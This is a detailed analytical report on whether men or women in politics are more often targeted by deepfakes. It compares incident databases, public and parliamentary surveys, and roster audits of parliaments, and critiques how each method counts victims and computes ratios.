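*Targets, Objectives, and Emerging Tactics of Political Deepfakes* (2024), a report by the security company Recorded Future, covers 82 deepfakes that targeted public figures in 38 countries between July 2023 and July 2024. They mostly impersonated heads of state and elected officials, and were commonly used for scams, false statements and electioneering. The published summary does not give the targets' sex, but most heads of state are men, so most of the targets were probably men.

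False statements usually target the opponents of the people making them. A rival campaign's advertisement showed a fake Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia, defending a government shutdown that critics said would hurt farmers. According to The Express Tribune (2026), the fake senator said, "I've only seen a farm on Instagram." The OECD's *AI Deepfakes Used to Mislead Voters in 2026 US Midterm Campaigns* (2026) reports that the Republican party's Senate campaign committee also used deepfake videos to misrepresent candidates. If parties nominate mostly men, most of these fakes will show men even if campaigns ignore an opponent's sex.

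Deepfakes also fabricate speech by women. *Fake images, real effects* (Barrientos-Báez, Piñeiro-Otero and Porto Renó, 2024) describes how someone used AI to alter the audio of a video call so that Ocasio-Cortez appeared to swear at Joe Biden and Nancy Pelosi. She is also the subject of dozens of pornographic deepfakes. The nine incidents involving her in the Cybernews tally could be of either kind.

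The number of false political videos is a poor guide to the damage they do. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (2026), which compares deepfake research with recorded harm, found no documented case in the major 2024 elections where investigators concluded that a synthetic political video had changed the result. Such a video can still damage a candidate's reputation or waste a campaign's time.

Resemble AI's 2025 report, summarised by the data-graphics site Voronoi, covers 1,567 incidents. The report calls the person whose likeness is used the "target" and the person harmed the "victim". A count of targets would therefore include a politician impersonated in a fraud, but not the saver who lost money.

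In its roundup for early 2026, the AI Incident Database (2026) noted that the same scam template can work across borders but often needs a familiar figure in each country. The impersonated person's authority also matters. Criminals impersonated Rubio and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, to try to reach foreign ministers, senators and governors, according to The Washington Times (2025). Security Management reports that the Rubio impersonator contacted people on the messaging app Signal under a name that looked like an email address. Wiles holds no elected office and most voters would not recognise her voice, but officials take her calls. This suggests that the office a person holds matters more in this kind of fraud than their sex.

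### Blackmail and fakes with two targets

Men can also be the main targets of sexual deepfakes when the purpose is blackmail. In 2024, blackmailers emailed faked sexual images to local councillors in South Korea, most of them men, and to ministers and officials in Singapore. This kind of blackmail requires only a portrait and an email address, both of which councils and ministries often publish. If the senders worked through published lists of officeholders, most victims would be men wherever most officeholders are men. Nobody has published the rates at which blackmailers targeted men and women in office, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

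Some sexual images have two targets. *When deepfakes become the new weapon in political battles*, an opinion column (Bhan, 2026), describes a young woman in India who alleges that leaders of a political group used AI to put her into a vulgar picture with the prime minister, Narendra Modi. She told the Delhi High Court that protesters carried the picture on banners, that someone posted it on pornographic sites and that she received threats. The court ordered Meta to remove the material within 24 hours and gave her police protection. The accused leaders have yet to reply.

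If the allegation is true, the aim was to discredit Modi, and an editor could reasonably record him as the target, but a private woman needed police protection. A database that records only the politician would count this as an attack on a man. If it also recorded the woman, it would include a female victim of a political deepfake, though not a woman in politics.

### What a count of AI fakes leaves out

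Many damaging fakes of women politicians involve no AI. Barrientos-Báez and colleagues interviewed 15 women in Spanish politics, collected false images of women politicians that fact-checkers had debunked, and searched adult sites for national figures. Most of the debunked images were cheapfakes, made without AI. The most common kind used misleading angles or crops, followed by simple retouching and real pictures with a false context. One camera angle made a greeting between the prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, and Yolanda Díaz, a party leader, look like a kiss. Someone slowed down a video of Isabel Díaz Ayuso, Madrid's regional president, to make her seem drunk.

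The researchers found AI fakes mainly on pornographic sites, including a face-swapped image of the party leader Inés Arrimadas. People had also passed off a porn actress who resembled Arrimadas as the politician. Viewers deceived by either would believe they had seen Arrimadas naked, but a count of deepfakes would include only the face-swapped image.

The study does not show that women face more cheapfakes than men. The researchers collected only images of women, chose them without a fixed sampling rule and reported no totals. The women they interviewed disagreed on whether they faced more abuse than male colleagues, but all said the abuse was different in kind. One said that "men are attacked more for what they say, women for what they represent". The images date from 2023 and earlier, when convincing fakes took more skill to make, so AI fakes may make up a larger share now.

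Another problem with counting only AI fakes is that the count will rise if abusers who used to slow down videos now generate new ones, even if the total amount of abuse stays the same. *Gendered disinformation as violence* (2025) treats cheapfakes and deepfakes as points on one continuum, which would avoid this problem. Wack and colleagues found that creators were no more likely to use newer tools than traditional editing for realistic, hostile fakes, but their sample contained only about eight such fakes, so more data could easily change that result.

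A count of AI use also includes many cases that are not abuse. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases that Wired had collected. These 39 included parodies and AI-translated campaign speeches. Walker and colleagues' database includes cheapfakes and records the purpose of each fake, so it could support a better comparison if someone added the sex of each target.

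### Why both claims can be true

The evidence on whether men or women in politics are targeted more differs by type of abuse. In the United States, at least 77% of reported incidents involving senior officials concern men, while 25 of the 26 members of Congress found in sexual deepfakes on dedicated sites were women. Even within sexual abuse, who is targeted more can change with the purpose, as the blackmail emails and Trump's place among the most frequent targets of sexualised Grok edits suggest.

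Combining the two kinds of evidence would not settle the matter. The total would show more men if it counted news incidents and more women if it counted images, because one audit can count as a single entry or as tens of thousands of mentions. The two claims have to be tested separately, by comparing men and women who hold the same office for one kind of abuse at a time.

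## Surveys of the public, of candidates and of members of parliament

Surveys can find cases that don't appear on deepfake sites or in the news, such as a fake nude seen only within one office or group of friends, because the person depicted may know about it. A survey also records how many men and women answered, so it gives the exposure rate for each sex rather than each sex's share of targets. But people can report only what they know about and are willing to disclose. In surveys of the general public, more men than women say they have been victims of sexual deepfakes.

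### Ten countries in 2023

The main evidence comes from Umbach, Henry and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery*. In May and June 2023 the polling company YouGov put their questions to 16,693 adults in the United States, Mexico, Australia, South Korea and six European countries. Altogether 2.2% said that someone had made a pornographic deepfake of them, shared one or threatened to share one. The answers by sex were:

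| Experience | Men | Women | Risk ratio, men to women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Someone made a deepfake of them | 1.6% | 0.7% | 2.23 |
| Someone threatened to share one | 1.6% | 0.8% | 1.91 |
| Someone shared one | 1.5% | 1.0% | 1.52 |

The gap for sharing is small enough to be due to chance, but the other two gaps are too large for that. The paper's text gives 2.6 as the ratio for receiving threats, but its table gives that figure for making threats, which men also reported more often.

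Because these rates are so low, the comparison rests on roughly 200 people who said someone had made a deepfake of them, and small misquotations matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2.2% as the share of people who said that someone had generated intimate images of them, but the correct figure is 1.2%. The rest of the 2.2% reported only sharing or threats.

### Why men report more

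The wording of the questions may be part of the answer. Umbach and colleagues first asked respondents whether, since the age of 18, anyone had digitally altered their face or body to show them nude or in a sexual way. They asked those who said yes whether the result was a video and, if it was, whether it was a deepfake. The deepfake count therefore leaves out still images made with nudifiers and anything that happened before the age of 18.

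*Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (Umbach, Henry and Beard, 2025), a later paper on the same survey, reports that 8.0% of respondents said yes to the first question alone, nearly seven times the 1.2%. That question is too broad to count deepfakes, because it includes pictures that someone altered by hand. Men still said yes more often than women, at 9.4% against 6.6%, but the ratio of men's rate to women's falls from 2.2 to 1.4. Men were almost twice as likely as women to call themselves "quite familiar" with deepfake pornography, so they may have been quicker to recognise a video as a deepfake.

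Blackmail is another possible explanation for men's higher reported rates. In *Sextortion*, which uses the same ten-country survey, 15.7% of men and 13.2% of women said that someone had threatened to circulate an intimate image of them, real or fake. Blackmailers do target men, including male officials, and their victims always know about it because they receive the threat. If blackmail fully explained men's lead over women, that lead should be widest for threats, but it is slightly wider for making deepfakes (2.23 against 1.91). A difference that small could be chance, and a blackmailed man would probably report both experiences, so the data neither confirm nor rule out the explanation.

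Many women may never learn that someone has made a fake nude of them. A man who makes one of a colleague for his own use, or to show his friends, has reason not to tell her. Umbach and colleagues raise this possibility in both papers, and one Danish woman in the survey wondered whether it had already happened to her. Such undercounting could reverse the result. Suppose every male victim knows, so that men's true rate is the 1.6% they reported, but only one in four female victims knows. Women's true rate would then be 0.7% × 4 = 2.8%, or 1.75 times men's. Nobody knows the real proportion, but the requests that Bouchaud and Semenzin logged on Hugging Face, where 95% of the people users tried to sexualise were women, suggest that many women are victims without knowing it.

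Umbach and colleagues also point out that the women on deepfake sites are mostly actors and musicians, who are unlikely to answer online surveys. This helps explain why surveys and site counts differ, but not why, among everyone else, men report being targeted more often than women.

### How careless answers can swamp a rare experience

Some people rush through surveys, misread questions or tick "yes" as a joke. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 respondents, or 1%, are real victims and all of them tick "yes". If 1% of the other 9,900 wrongly tick "yes", that adds 99 people. In total, 199 people, or 2.0%, tick "yes", and about half of them are not victims.

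Such errors can also hide a difference between the sexes. Suppose that the sample has 5,000 women and 5,000 men, and that the true rate is 1.5% for women and 0.5% for men:

| Group | Real victims | Share of the others who wrongly tick "yes" | False victims | Reported rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Women | 75 | 1% | 49 | 2.5% |
| Men | 25 | 1% | 50 | 1.5% |
| Men, if they are more careless | 25 | 2% | 100 | 2.5% |

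Women in this example are three times as likely as men to be victims. The survey would show a ratio of only 1.7 if men and women were equally likely to answer carelessly, and no difference if men were twice as likely as women to do so. The problem almost disappears for common experiences. If half of all candidates have faced abuse, the same 1% of careless answers raises the result from 50% to 50.5%.

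YouGov screened out bots and people who answered too fast, and it checked the written answers by hand, but those checks would not catch everyone. A person who ticks "yes" to everything would pass all three steps of the deepfake question. The results show small signs of careless answering. Slightly more people said that someone had shared a deepfake of them (1.3%) than said that someone had made one (1.2%), although nobody can share a deepfake that does not exist. Men were also about twice as likely as women to say they had made deepfakes of others, which could be because more men ticked "yes" to everything or because some men make fakes of each other. Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking about something that cannot have happened to anyone and seeing who says yes.

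Careless answers are probably not the only cause. Umbach and colleagues cite an earlier survey by Flynn and colleagues in which men were also more likely than women to report altered intimate images of themselves. Men are probably victims more often than site counts suggest, but the surveys cannot show whether they are victims more often than women.

### Equal exposure and unequal harm

Deepfakes are one part of what researchers call image-based sexual abuse, which covers taking, making, stealing, sharing or threatening to share intimate images without consent. Across the ten countries, 22.7% of men and 22.3% of women reported experiencing at least one of these. But in South Korea, 24.0% of women and 13.6% of men reported abuse, while in Belgium the rate was higher among men.

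Male and female victims reported different experiences. Women were 1.69 times as likely as men to report harm to their mental health and twice as likely to say that the same person had abused them in other ways. Men were more likely to find the episode funny or flattering. One Australian man said, "We're all army boys who were having a laugh." The total counts him the same as a woman whose former partner threatens to send a fake to her employer.

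Horseplay may also explain why more teenage boys than girls reported deepfakes of themselves in a recent survey. Renzella (2026), in *Gender Differences in AI Literacy Workshop Outcomes and Deepfake Engagement*, surveyed school students before a workshop on AI, and 12.1% of the boys said there was deepfake content of them, against 6.0% of the girls. The percentages imply about 100 students of each sex, so the gap is roughly twelve boys against six girls, which is not statistically significant. The question covered deepfakes of any kind, including a friend's face on a film character. Boys were also more than twice as likely to have shared a deepfake (23.2% against 10.0%), so many of them were probably swapping jokes.

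### Candidates in British elections

A survey of 16,693 adults will include few politicians, if any, so people in politics need separate surveys. The UK's Electoral Commission regularly asks candidates about abuse. Most of what it has published concerns harassment in general, which is so common that the results are of very little use for studying deepfakes.

Survey figures also depend heavily on the question asked. In the Electoral Commission's *No place for abuse and intimidation at May elections* (2026), 61% of respondents who had stood in England's 2025 local elections had experienced "harassment or security threats". Six months later the Commission reported on the 2026 local elections. A councillor's blog post, *The abuse that threatens democracy* (Black, 2026), quotes the Independent's account, in which 55% of candidates had experienced intimidation or abuse, up from 47% the year before.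 The figure for 2025 is therefore either 61% or 47%, and comparing the 61% with the 55% would wrongly suggest that abuse had fallen. *Rise in local election abuse prompts call for stronger protections* (Lepone, 2026) put the increase at 34%, twice the 17% rise from 47% to 55%, so that figure presumably comes from another question.

After the 2024 general election, 55% of the candidates who answered the Commission's survey reported problems with harassment, according to Local Government Lawyer. Candidates who have had such problems have more reason to reply, so all of these percentages may be too high.

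The Commission's chief executive, Vijay Rangarajan, told a committee of the UK Parliament that women were twice as likely as men to experience harassment at the 2024 general election. He gave no separate rates. If a third of respondents were women, an overall rate of 55% would mean that about 83% of women and 41% of men had problems. A gap that wide is possible, but he may have meant a narrower type of harassment or a ratio of odds. Either way, the comparison covers shouting at hustings as well as fake nudes.

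Police records would show much less abuse than the surveys do. In the 2026 survey that Black quotes, only 15% of the candidates who had faced abuse told the police.

### Members of parliament

The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), the global organisation of national parliaments, ran the only survey here that asked male and female members of parliament (MPs) the same question about sexual images. For its report, *When the public turns hostile*, Bergia and Weinberg (2026) invited every MP in Argentina, Benin, Italy, Malaysia and the Netherlands, along with a random sample of 3,390 MPs worldwide. They received 519 replies between November 2024 and August 2025.

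The IPU (2026) reported that 76% of women and 68% of men in the five countries had faced violence from the public, including insults and false news, online or offline. The rate for women was only 1.1 times the rate for men, and much of the difference between them lies in the kind of abuse. In the worldwide survey, 22% of men and 15% of women reported offline violence, while almost all reports of sexual harassment came from women.

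In Argentina, 82% of women and 69.8% of men had faced online violence. Bergia and Weinberg report that women's odds were more than twice as high as men's, but comparing odds overstates the difference in likelihood when an experience is this common. Women were only about 1.2 times as likely as men to have faced it.

The survey item closest to deepfakes covers the dissemination of sexual images. It does not separate AI-made images from real ones, and it leaves out fakes that someone made but kept or used only as a threat. In Argentina, one MP out of 159 reported this happening in the past year. In the worldwide survey, four out of 115 reported it over their whole careers. Bergia and Weinberg write that sexual harassment and sexual images appeared to affect women more in Argentina, but the comparison rests on three reports at most.

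Response rates also limit these results. Nearly half of Argentina's MPs replied (159 of 329), but only 3.4% of the worldwide sample did, so the worldwide rate could be too high if victims were more likely to reply. For example, if 2% of the 3,390 MPs were victims of sexual deepfakes, and 15% of victims replied but only 3% of everyone else, there would be about 10 replies from victims and 100 from others, and the measured rate would be 9%. Bergia and Weinberg call the worldwide results exploratory.

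Of the 115 MPs who responded to the worldwide survey, 55 (48%) reported receiving online insults. The summary gives much higher figures, 89% of men and 94% of women, which can only refer to MPs who had already said that they faced online violence.

Two other IPU publications add little on who is targeted. *60% of women MPs from Asia-Pacific report online gender-based violence* (2025) is based on interviews with 150 women who were MPs or parliamentary staff in 33 countries. No men were interviewed, so the 60% cannot show a difference between the sexes. In *Combating non-consensual intimate imagery* (2026), a guide for legislators, the IPU states that AI-made intimate images disproportionately target women, including women parliamentarians. The figures it lists on the extent of the problem cover women in general, children and students, and none gives a rate for MPs.

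### Women in public life

A newer survey included a direct question about manipulated images, but it did not cover politicians. Posetti and Williams (2026) describe it in *Nudification, 'synthetic' rape... online violence against female journalists is an escalating crisis*. Their team surveyed 641 women journalists, human rights defenders and activists in 119 countries in late 2025 for a UN Women report. Nearly a quarter had experienced online violence that involved AI in some way, but only 6%, or about 38 women, said that abusers had used deepfakes or other manipulated images against them.

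The 6% includes cheapfakes and non-sexual fakes, so the rate for sexual deepfakes alone cannot be higher. The overall figure is close to the 6.6% of women in the ten-country survey who reported an altered nude or sexual image. The questions, countries and years differ too much for a real comparison, but the similarity is a reason not to assume that a survey of prominent women will always show a higher rate than a survey of the public.

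Set side by side, the questions vary as much as the answers:

| Survey | Who answered | Closest question to a sexual deepfake | Answered yes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Umbach and colleagues | 16,693 adults | A deepfake video that someone made of them | Men 1.6%, women 0.7% |
| Umbach and colleagues | The same adults | A digitally altered nude or sexual image | Men 9.4%, women 6.6% |
| Renzella | About 200 school students | Any deepfake of them | Boys 12.1%, girls 6.0% |
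| Bergia and Weinberg | 159 MPs in Argentina | Circulation of sexual images | 1 MP |
| Bergia and Weinberg | 115 MPs worldwide | Circulation of sexual images | 4 MPs |
| Posetti and Williams | 641 women in public life | Deepfakes or other manipulated images | 6% |

A survey that could test whether women in politics are disproportionately exposed would ask men and women in the same parliament whether anyone had used AI to make a nude or sexual image of them. It would ask separately about the making of images, sharing and threats, and how each victim found out. Most of the parliament would need to reply. The survey would still miss politicians who do not know that such images of them exist, so the researchers would have to check the answers against a search for the images.

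### Individual cases

Gráinne Seoige, a television journalist, stood in Galway West in Ireland's 2024 general election. During the campaign, somebody circulated an AI-made pornographic image of her on WhatsApp, according to Elect Her's *Women politics and AI*. She tried to suppress what had happened and kept campaigning, then spoke publicly about the trauma in January 2026. She now campaigns for better protection and has described how hard it is to identify the people responsible.

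Seoige's case shows how hard it is to assign a victim to a category. She was already a well-known broadcaster, so whoever made the image may have been attacking her as a candidate, a celebrity or both.

In Britain, someone made an AI video of the Labour MP Jess Asato being chloroformed in preparation for rape. Posetti and Williams note that Asato campaigns for tougher laws against this kind of abuse, so the video may have been retaliation. A survey question about nude images might not capture a video like this, because it need not contain any nudity.

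Heads of government are also targets. In early May 2026, Giorgia Meloni spoke publicly about a fake photograph of her in a chemise that had gone viral. Wesolowski and Ali also name Azma Bukhari, a minister in Pakistan's Punjab province, among the women affected by sexualised AI images. These cases show that the abuse reaches women at different levels of politics and in different countries, but they cannot show how often, because any such list omits women who kept quiet.

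### Careers and votes

The evidence that abuse drives people out of politics is mostly about abuse in general, not deepfakes. HateAid, a German organisation that supports people who face digital violence, found that 22% of affected women in politics had considered leaving. In the IPU's worldwide survey, 20 of the 115 MPs, or 17%, had considered not running for office and eight had considered resigning. Many people who consider leaving may never do so, but a survey of people still in politics also misses those who have already left.

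Smaller forms of withdrawal are more common. Posetti and Williams report that 41% of the women they surveyed censored themselves on social media to avoid further abuse, and about a fifth did so at work. The IPU's guide quotes Dominique O'Rourke, a Canadian MP who paused her posts on X after the Grok scandal. In the Electoral Commission's survey of 2025 candidates, 71% avoided some campaigning for fear of abuse, although only 61% had experienced harassment or security threats. At least one in ten therefore changed their behaviour without having experienced either. This suggests that even a small number of deepfakes could deter many women who only hear about them.

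Effects on voters are harder to establish. *Almost one in three voters saw 'deepfake' AI content of candidates* (Lepper, 2026) reports a poll of more than 2,000 voters by the think tank Demos before Britain's May 2026 local elections. Thirty per cent had seen a deepfake or other AI-generated content about a candidate or politician. One widely shared clip could account for most of that figure, which also includes harmless content.

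The clearest electoral example is a non-sexual fake video from Ireland's 2025 presidential election, which showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race and urged her supporters not to vote. Ball (2026), in *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours*, reports Rangarajan's view that a similar fake in Britain would "move a significant amount of votes". Connolly won, although the video may have lost her some votes.

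Sexual deepfakes probably work differently, because they can humiliate a candidate even when every voter knows they are fake. To test whether they also change how voters judge her, researchers could invent a candidate, tell a randomly chosen group of voters that someone had made a sexual deepfake of her, tell another group nothing, and compare how the two groups rate her. Repeating this with an invented man would show whether any damage depends on the candidate's sex. Using fictional candidates would avoid spreading a deepfake of a real person.

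## Searching for every member of a parliament

In a roster audit, researchers search deepfake sites for every name on a complete list, such as all the members of a parliament. The search can find fakes that the politicians don't know about, and it lets researchers calculate an exposure rate for each sex.

Researchers have published three audits of this kind, covering the US Congress (December 2024), the national parliaments of the European Union (September 2026) and the European Parliament (October 2026). In each one, women turned up at many times the rate of men. In the two European audits, though, most of the people who turned up had no fake image online when the researchers looked.

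### How the search works

*Who Gets Deepfaked?* (Shultz, 2026) gives the fullest account of the method. Shultz audited the national parliaments for Agora Digitale Transformation, a Berlin think tank, starting with the roughly 6,218 members of their lower or only chambers. He left out vacant seats, and he left out non-binary members and members without a party because those groups were too small to analyse. That left 5,872 names, 94.4% of the total.

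He then listed 160 websites known to host sexual deepfakes, leaked pictures of celebrities or covert photographs of women in public life. The choice of sites can affect the result. The American Sunlight Project, a Washington organisation that researches disinformation, found the 11 sites for its audit of Congress by searching Google for phrases, according to USA Today's *Women lawmakers 70 times more likely to be victims of deepfake porn* (2024). One phrase combined "deepfake" with "congress", which would favour sites that already featured members of Congress. That could raise the rate for Congress as a whole, but there is no obvious reason it would raise the rate for women more than for men.

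Searching 160 sites for 5,872 names by hand would take months, so Shultz automated the searches with Google's custom search engines, which cover only the sites a user chooses. He built eight engines with 20 sites in each and ran every name through them between 16 and 20 July 2026, for a total of nearly 47,000 searches. Names turned up on 36 of the 160 sites. He did not download any images or contact anyone who makes or distributes them. The American Sunlight Project also searched for nicknames and abbreviations, and put names in quotation marks to search for the exact phrase.

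Someone then has to sort the results, because a name can appear on a deepfake site for many reasons. Shultz used six categories to separate a deepfake that is still online from, for example, a link to a nudifier beside a member's biography or a search result for a page that no longer exists.

To check that the engines did not return results for every name, he also searched for 100 invented names. Ninety-three returned nothing, and the other seven matched real adult performers. He then compared women with men using a regression that controlled for age, prominence and several other factors.

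### Turning the counts into rates

The American Sunlight Project's *Deepfake Pornography Targeting Members of Congress* gives the rate for men as one in 386, or about 0.26%. The 19th, the news organisation that first reported the audit, put the rate for women at nearly 16%. Since the researchers found deepfakes of 25 women, there must have been about 157 women in total.

For the national parliaments, Saliou (2026), in *Union européenne : 138 députées victimes de deepfakes pornographiques*, gives rates of 7.3% for women and 0.2% for men. If 138 women are 7.3% of the women searched for, Shultz searched for about 1,890 women and 3,980 men. *Gender Balance in Politics 2025*, from the EU's gender-equality institute, EIGE, gives a similar figure for women, 33.2% of these chambers, or about 1,950 of the 5,872 members. Nine men out of 3,980 is about one in 440, so the "one in five hundred men" in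 Shultz's summary seems to come from rounding the rate to 0.2%.

Women made up 38.7% of the European Parliament at the start of its current term, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Proportion of men and women in the European Parliament* (2024). That is about 279 of 720 members.

| | US Congress | EU national parliaments | European Parliament |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sites searched | 11 | 160 | 200 |
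| Women found | 25 of about 157 (15.9%) | 138 of about 1,890 (7.3%) | 46 of about 279 (16.5%) |
| Men found | 1 of 386 (0.26%) | 9 of about 3,980 (0.23%) | 4 of about 441 (0.91%) |
| Risk ratio | 61 | 32 | 18 |
| 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio | 8 to 450 | 16 to 63 | 7 to 50 |
| Odds ratio | 73 | 35 | 22 |
| Published ratio | 70 | 33 | None |

The confidence intervals show roughly how far chance alone could move each risk ratio. They are wide because the researchers found so few men, and they overlap, so the table does not show that the gap is larger in Congress than in the European Parliament. But even the lowest figure, 7, would be a large gap.

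The table also can't show whether members of the European Parliament (MEPs) are at more risk than national politicians, because Shultz and colleagues searched for the MEPs ten weeks later and on 40 more sites.

### Where "70 times" comes from

The American Sunlight Project announced that women in Congress were "70 times more likely" than men to appear in sexual deepfakes. The women's rate was 61 times the men's, and their odds were 73 times as high (25/132 for women and 1/385 for men). The published figure is closer to the odds ratio, and the researchers also examined age, party, state and ethnicity, so the 70 is probably an odds ratio from a regression that included some of these factors. Reading it as "70 times as likely" overstates the gap by about 14%.

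That error is small next to the uncertainty in the men's rate, which depends on one person. A second man would have made the risk ratio 31, so the counts are safer to report. They are 25 women out of about 157 and one man out of 386.

The 33 for national parliaments is also an odds ratio, but exposure there is rare enough that the risk ratio is almost the same. Shultz used Firth's correction, a form of logistic regression designed for rare events. Ordinary logistic regression tends to exaggerate the ratio when one group has very few cases, and it gives no usable answer when a group has none. If sex is the only factor in the model, Firth's correction amounts to adding half a person to each of the four counts (women found, women not found, men found and men not found). This gives (138.5/1,752.5) / (9.5/3,971.5) = 33, the same as the published figure, which suggests that adjusting for age, prominence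 and other factors hardly changed the ratio.

### One in six, or one in 35

The headline figure from the audit of the European Parliament was one in six women MEPs. Shultz and colleagues sorted what they found under five codes:

| Code | What the researchers found | MEPs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C | A manipulated sexual image, live on a site | 8 |
| G | A gateway page for the member | 22 |
| S | Another findable result for the member's name, such as a named page, source photographs or a forum request for a fake | 11 |
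| S- | A search record that leads to nothing findable | 37 |
| R | A search record from a site that the authorities have taken down | 26 |

The counts add up to 104 although only 50 members are involved, because a member can have several codes. The most common are the two for dead results, meaning records that remain in Google's index although the content has gone or may never have existed. Forty-six members had at least one dead result, and since 37 + 26 = 63, 17 of them must have had both kinds. Only four had no dead result at all. (The 46 members with dead results are probably not exactly the 46 women, because almost all the men in the audit of national parliaments had only dead results.)

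The overlap also means we can't tell exactly how many members had a live result. The number is at least 22, since that many had a gateway page, and at most 41 (8 + 22 + 11), if nobody had more than one of the live codes. Between nine and 28 members therefore had only dead results.

The rate for women depends on which codes count:

- With all five codes, it is 46 of 279, or one in six.
- With the three live codes, it is between 6% and 15%, depending on the overlap and on how many of the four men had a live result.
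- With live images only, it is eight of 279, or 2.9%. That is one in 35.

The "one in six" figure is a reasonable measure only of how many women have any trace on these sites or in Google's record of them. All eight members with live images were women, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. If abusers had chosen members without regard to sex, the chance of all eight being women would have been about one in 2,000.

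The pattern is similar in the national parliaments. Rochel (2026) reports in *Mindestens 147 Abgeordnete wurden Ziel sexualisierter Deepfakes* that the search led directly to fake sexual images or videos in only 38 of 147 cases. Shultz counted a downloadable likeness model on Hugging Face as one of these. He also included fewer than ten images of women that may be cheapfakes made with Photoshop. At least 37 of the 38 politicians must be women, because eight of the nine men had only dead results. That is about one woman in 50, compared with the published figure of one in 14.

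Some news reports missed this distinction. *Una de cada seis eurodiputadas, afectadas por contenido pornográfico 'deepfake' en línea* (2026), a wire story in ABC Color, reported that at least 46 women and four men in the European Parliament had appeared in fake pornographic images, but the correct number of members with live images is eight. Tech Times UK's *Deepfake Porn Targets 138 EU Women Politicians* (2026) correctly reported that 38 national politicians had live fakes, but wrongly said that all the others appeared on gateway pages. At least eight of them, the men with only dead results, did not.

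### What a gateway page does

The gateway pages typically look like a newsfeed about one politician, with links to nudifiers. To make a fake nude, a visitor only has to copy a portrait and follow a link. Tech Times UK reports that several of the pages in the audit of national parliaments also rated the women's bodies and linked to their social media accounts.

The site does not need to host any illegal image for this to work. The visitor makes the fake and may never upload it, so a search for live images would miss the abuse that the page encourages. This is a good reason to include gateway pages in an audit, but there are also reasons to count them separately. A page does not show that anyone has used it, and a site owner could have built hundreds of them automatically from lists of politicians. If so, the 22 MEPs with gateway pages show whom site owners expect their customers to want, not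 how many customers have acted.

Site owners also have little reason to build these pages for men. Shultz notes that many nudifiers do not work on pictures of men in *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, a blog post for the European Digital Media Observatory that has the same title as his audit. Some of the difference between the sexes on gateway pages may therefore come from the tools' limits, as well as from whom abusers dislike.

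Traffic records from the sites would help establish how much people use them. Investigators who seize a site may be able to get these records, but outside researchers can't get them from a search engine.

### Dead results and the men

Counting dead results makes the abuse look more common but the gap between the sexes look smaller. In the audit of national parliaments, eight of the nine men would have dropped out if Shultz had counted only findable content. Counting only live images leaves either 37 women and one man, a risk ratio of about 78, or 38 women and no men, which gives no finite ratio.

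A dead result may be all that remains of a real deepfake, or it may be spam. Some sites fill their pages with well-known names to attract search traffic, whether or not they have any pictures of those people. Shultz and colleagues allow for this in describing their S- code, which includes records of content that never existed. Such spam could easily include men, since spammers only need names that people search for.

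Dead results are weak evidence that an image ever existed, so it is hard to tell whether the men's dead results reflect a low level of real abuse or none at all. Dead results may still distress the people they name, and those that remain after a takedown are a problem for search engines to fix.

### When the name belongs to someone else

Seven of the 100 invented names matched adult performers. Shultz evidently recognised the seven as other people, and he presumably did the same with the real names. If he had counted every match as a politician, the method would be useless, because 7% is almost the same as the 7.3% of women he found. Ministers and party leaders also turned up more often than junior members, which chance matches would not produce, since a shared name should be about as likely at any rank.

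Some mistaken matches may remain, particularly for women. Only 0.23% of the men turned up at all, so undetected mistaken matches must be very rare among male names. Female names have no similar limit, and women are probably most of the performers listed on these sites. If Shultz missed one mistaken match in ten, 0.7% of women would have a false hit. Removing those roughly 13 errors from the 138 women would lower the risk ratio from 32 to 29. The gap would remain even if the error were much larger.

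The problem is more serious for the US figures, because the American Sunlight Project counted mentions as well as people. Its researchers warned that common names could inflate the counts, and that putting names in quotation marks reduces false matches but doesn't eliminate them. One senator who shares a name with a popular performer could add thousands of false mentions.

### Mentions mistaken for images

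The American Sunlight Project's 35,239 mentions of members of Congress average about 1,355 for each of the 26 people. The count records how often a name appeared, without its context, so one video could produce a mention in its title, another in its tags and more on every page that recommends it. A forum comment that names a senator would also count. The project's announcement nonetheless calls the mentions "instances" of deepfake content and, in a subheading, "pieces" of sexual abuse.

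The number of mentions doesn't show how many images there are. The average is also likely to be misleading, because a few very famous members may account for most of the total. The count of 26 people is a sounder basis for comparing men and women, although it includes members whose material had already disappeared.

The audit recorded what was online in early November 2024. A repeat a few weeks later would have given a lower figure, because sites removed much of the material after the researchers told members about it. Likewise, New York prosecutors seized eight of the 160 sites shortly before Shultz published his audit, so 19 of the 147 politicians were no longer exposed.

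### Sites that nobody searched

The choice of sites may bias the audits towards finding fakes of women. Both European audits include sites for covert photographs of women in public life, and Shultz does not mention any sites that specialise in sexual fakes of men. If such sites exist and feature politicians, the audits would miss them and exaggerate the gap between women and men.

A gap this wide would be hard to explain that way, though. If men in national parliaments appeared on deepfake sites at the same rate as women, about 290 of them would be there. Shultz found nine, so he would have had to miss more than 280.

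A custom search engine finds only what Google has indexed, so a roster audit would probably have missed the fake of the Irish candidate Gráinne Seoige, which circulated on WhatsApp. These searches also targeted specialised deepfake sites rather than social networks, so they would be unlikely to find posts like those the French MEP Emma Fourreau complained about in July 2026. According to Saliou, she said that accounts belonging to political opponents had manipulated her image with AI.

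The audits would also miss the blackmail emails sent to South Korean councillors, most of them men. They can therefore show that women in parliament appear on deepfake sites far more often than their male colleagues, but they can't show the same for every kind of sexual deepfake. Shultz argues that nobody can reasonably estimate the scale of the problem until platforms and web hosts cooperate.

The 138 women came from 22 of the 27 countries, but politicians in the other five aren't necessarily safer. A small parliament with 20 women would have about a one in five chance of no hits even if each woman had the average 7.3% risk. Searches could also miss women because of how their names are spelled. Greek and Bulgarian names, for example, have several spellings in the Latin alphabet, and a search for one may not find the others.

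### One researcher behind several audits

Benjamin Shultz is the sole named author of the September audit and the first author of the October one. He is also lead researcher at the American Sunlight Project, and in his blog post he describes the audit of Congress as "our work". The three audits are therefore closer to one method applied to three groups of politicians than to three independent studies. All three used a Google custom search engine, so if Google indexes pages about women more thoroughly than pages about men, all three would be skewed in the same way.

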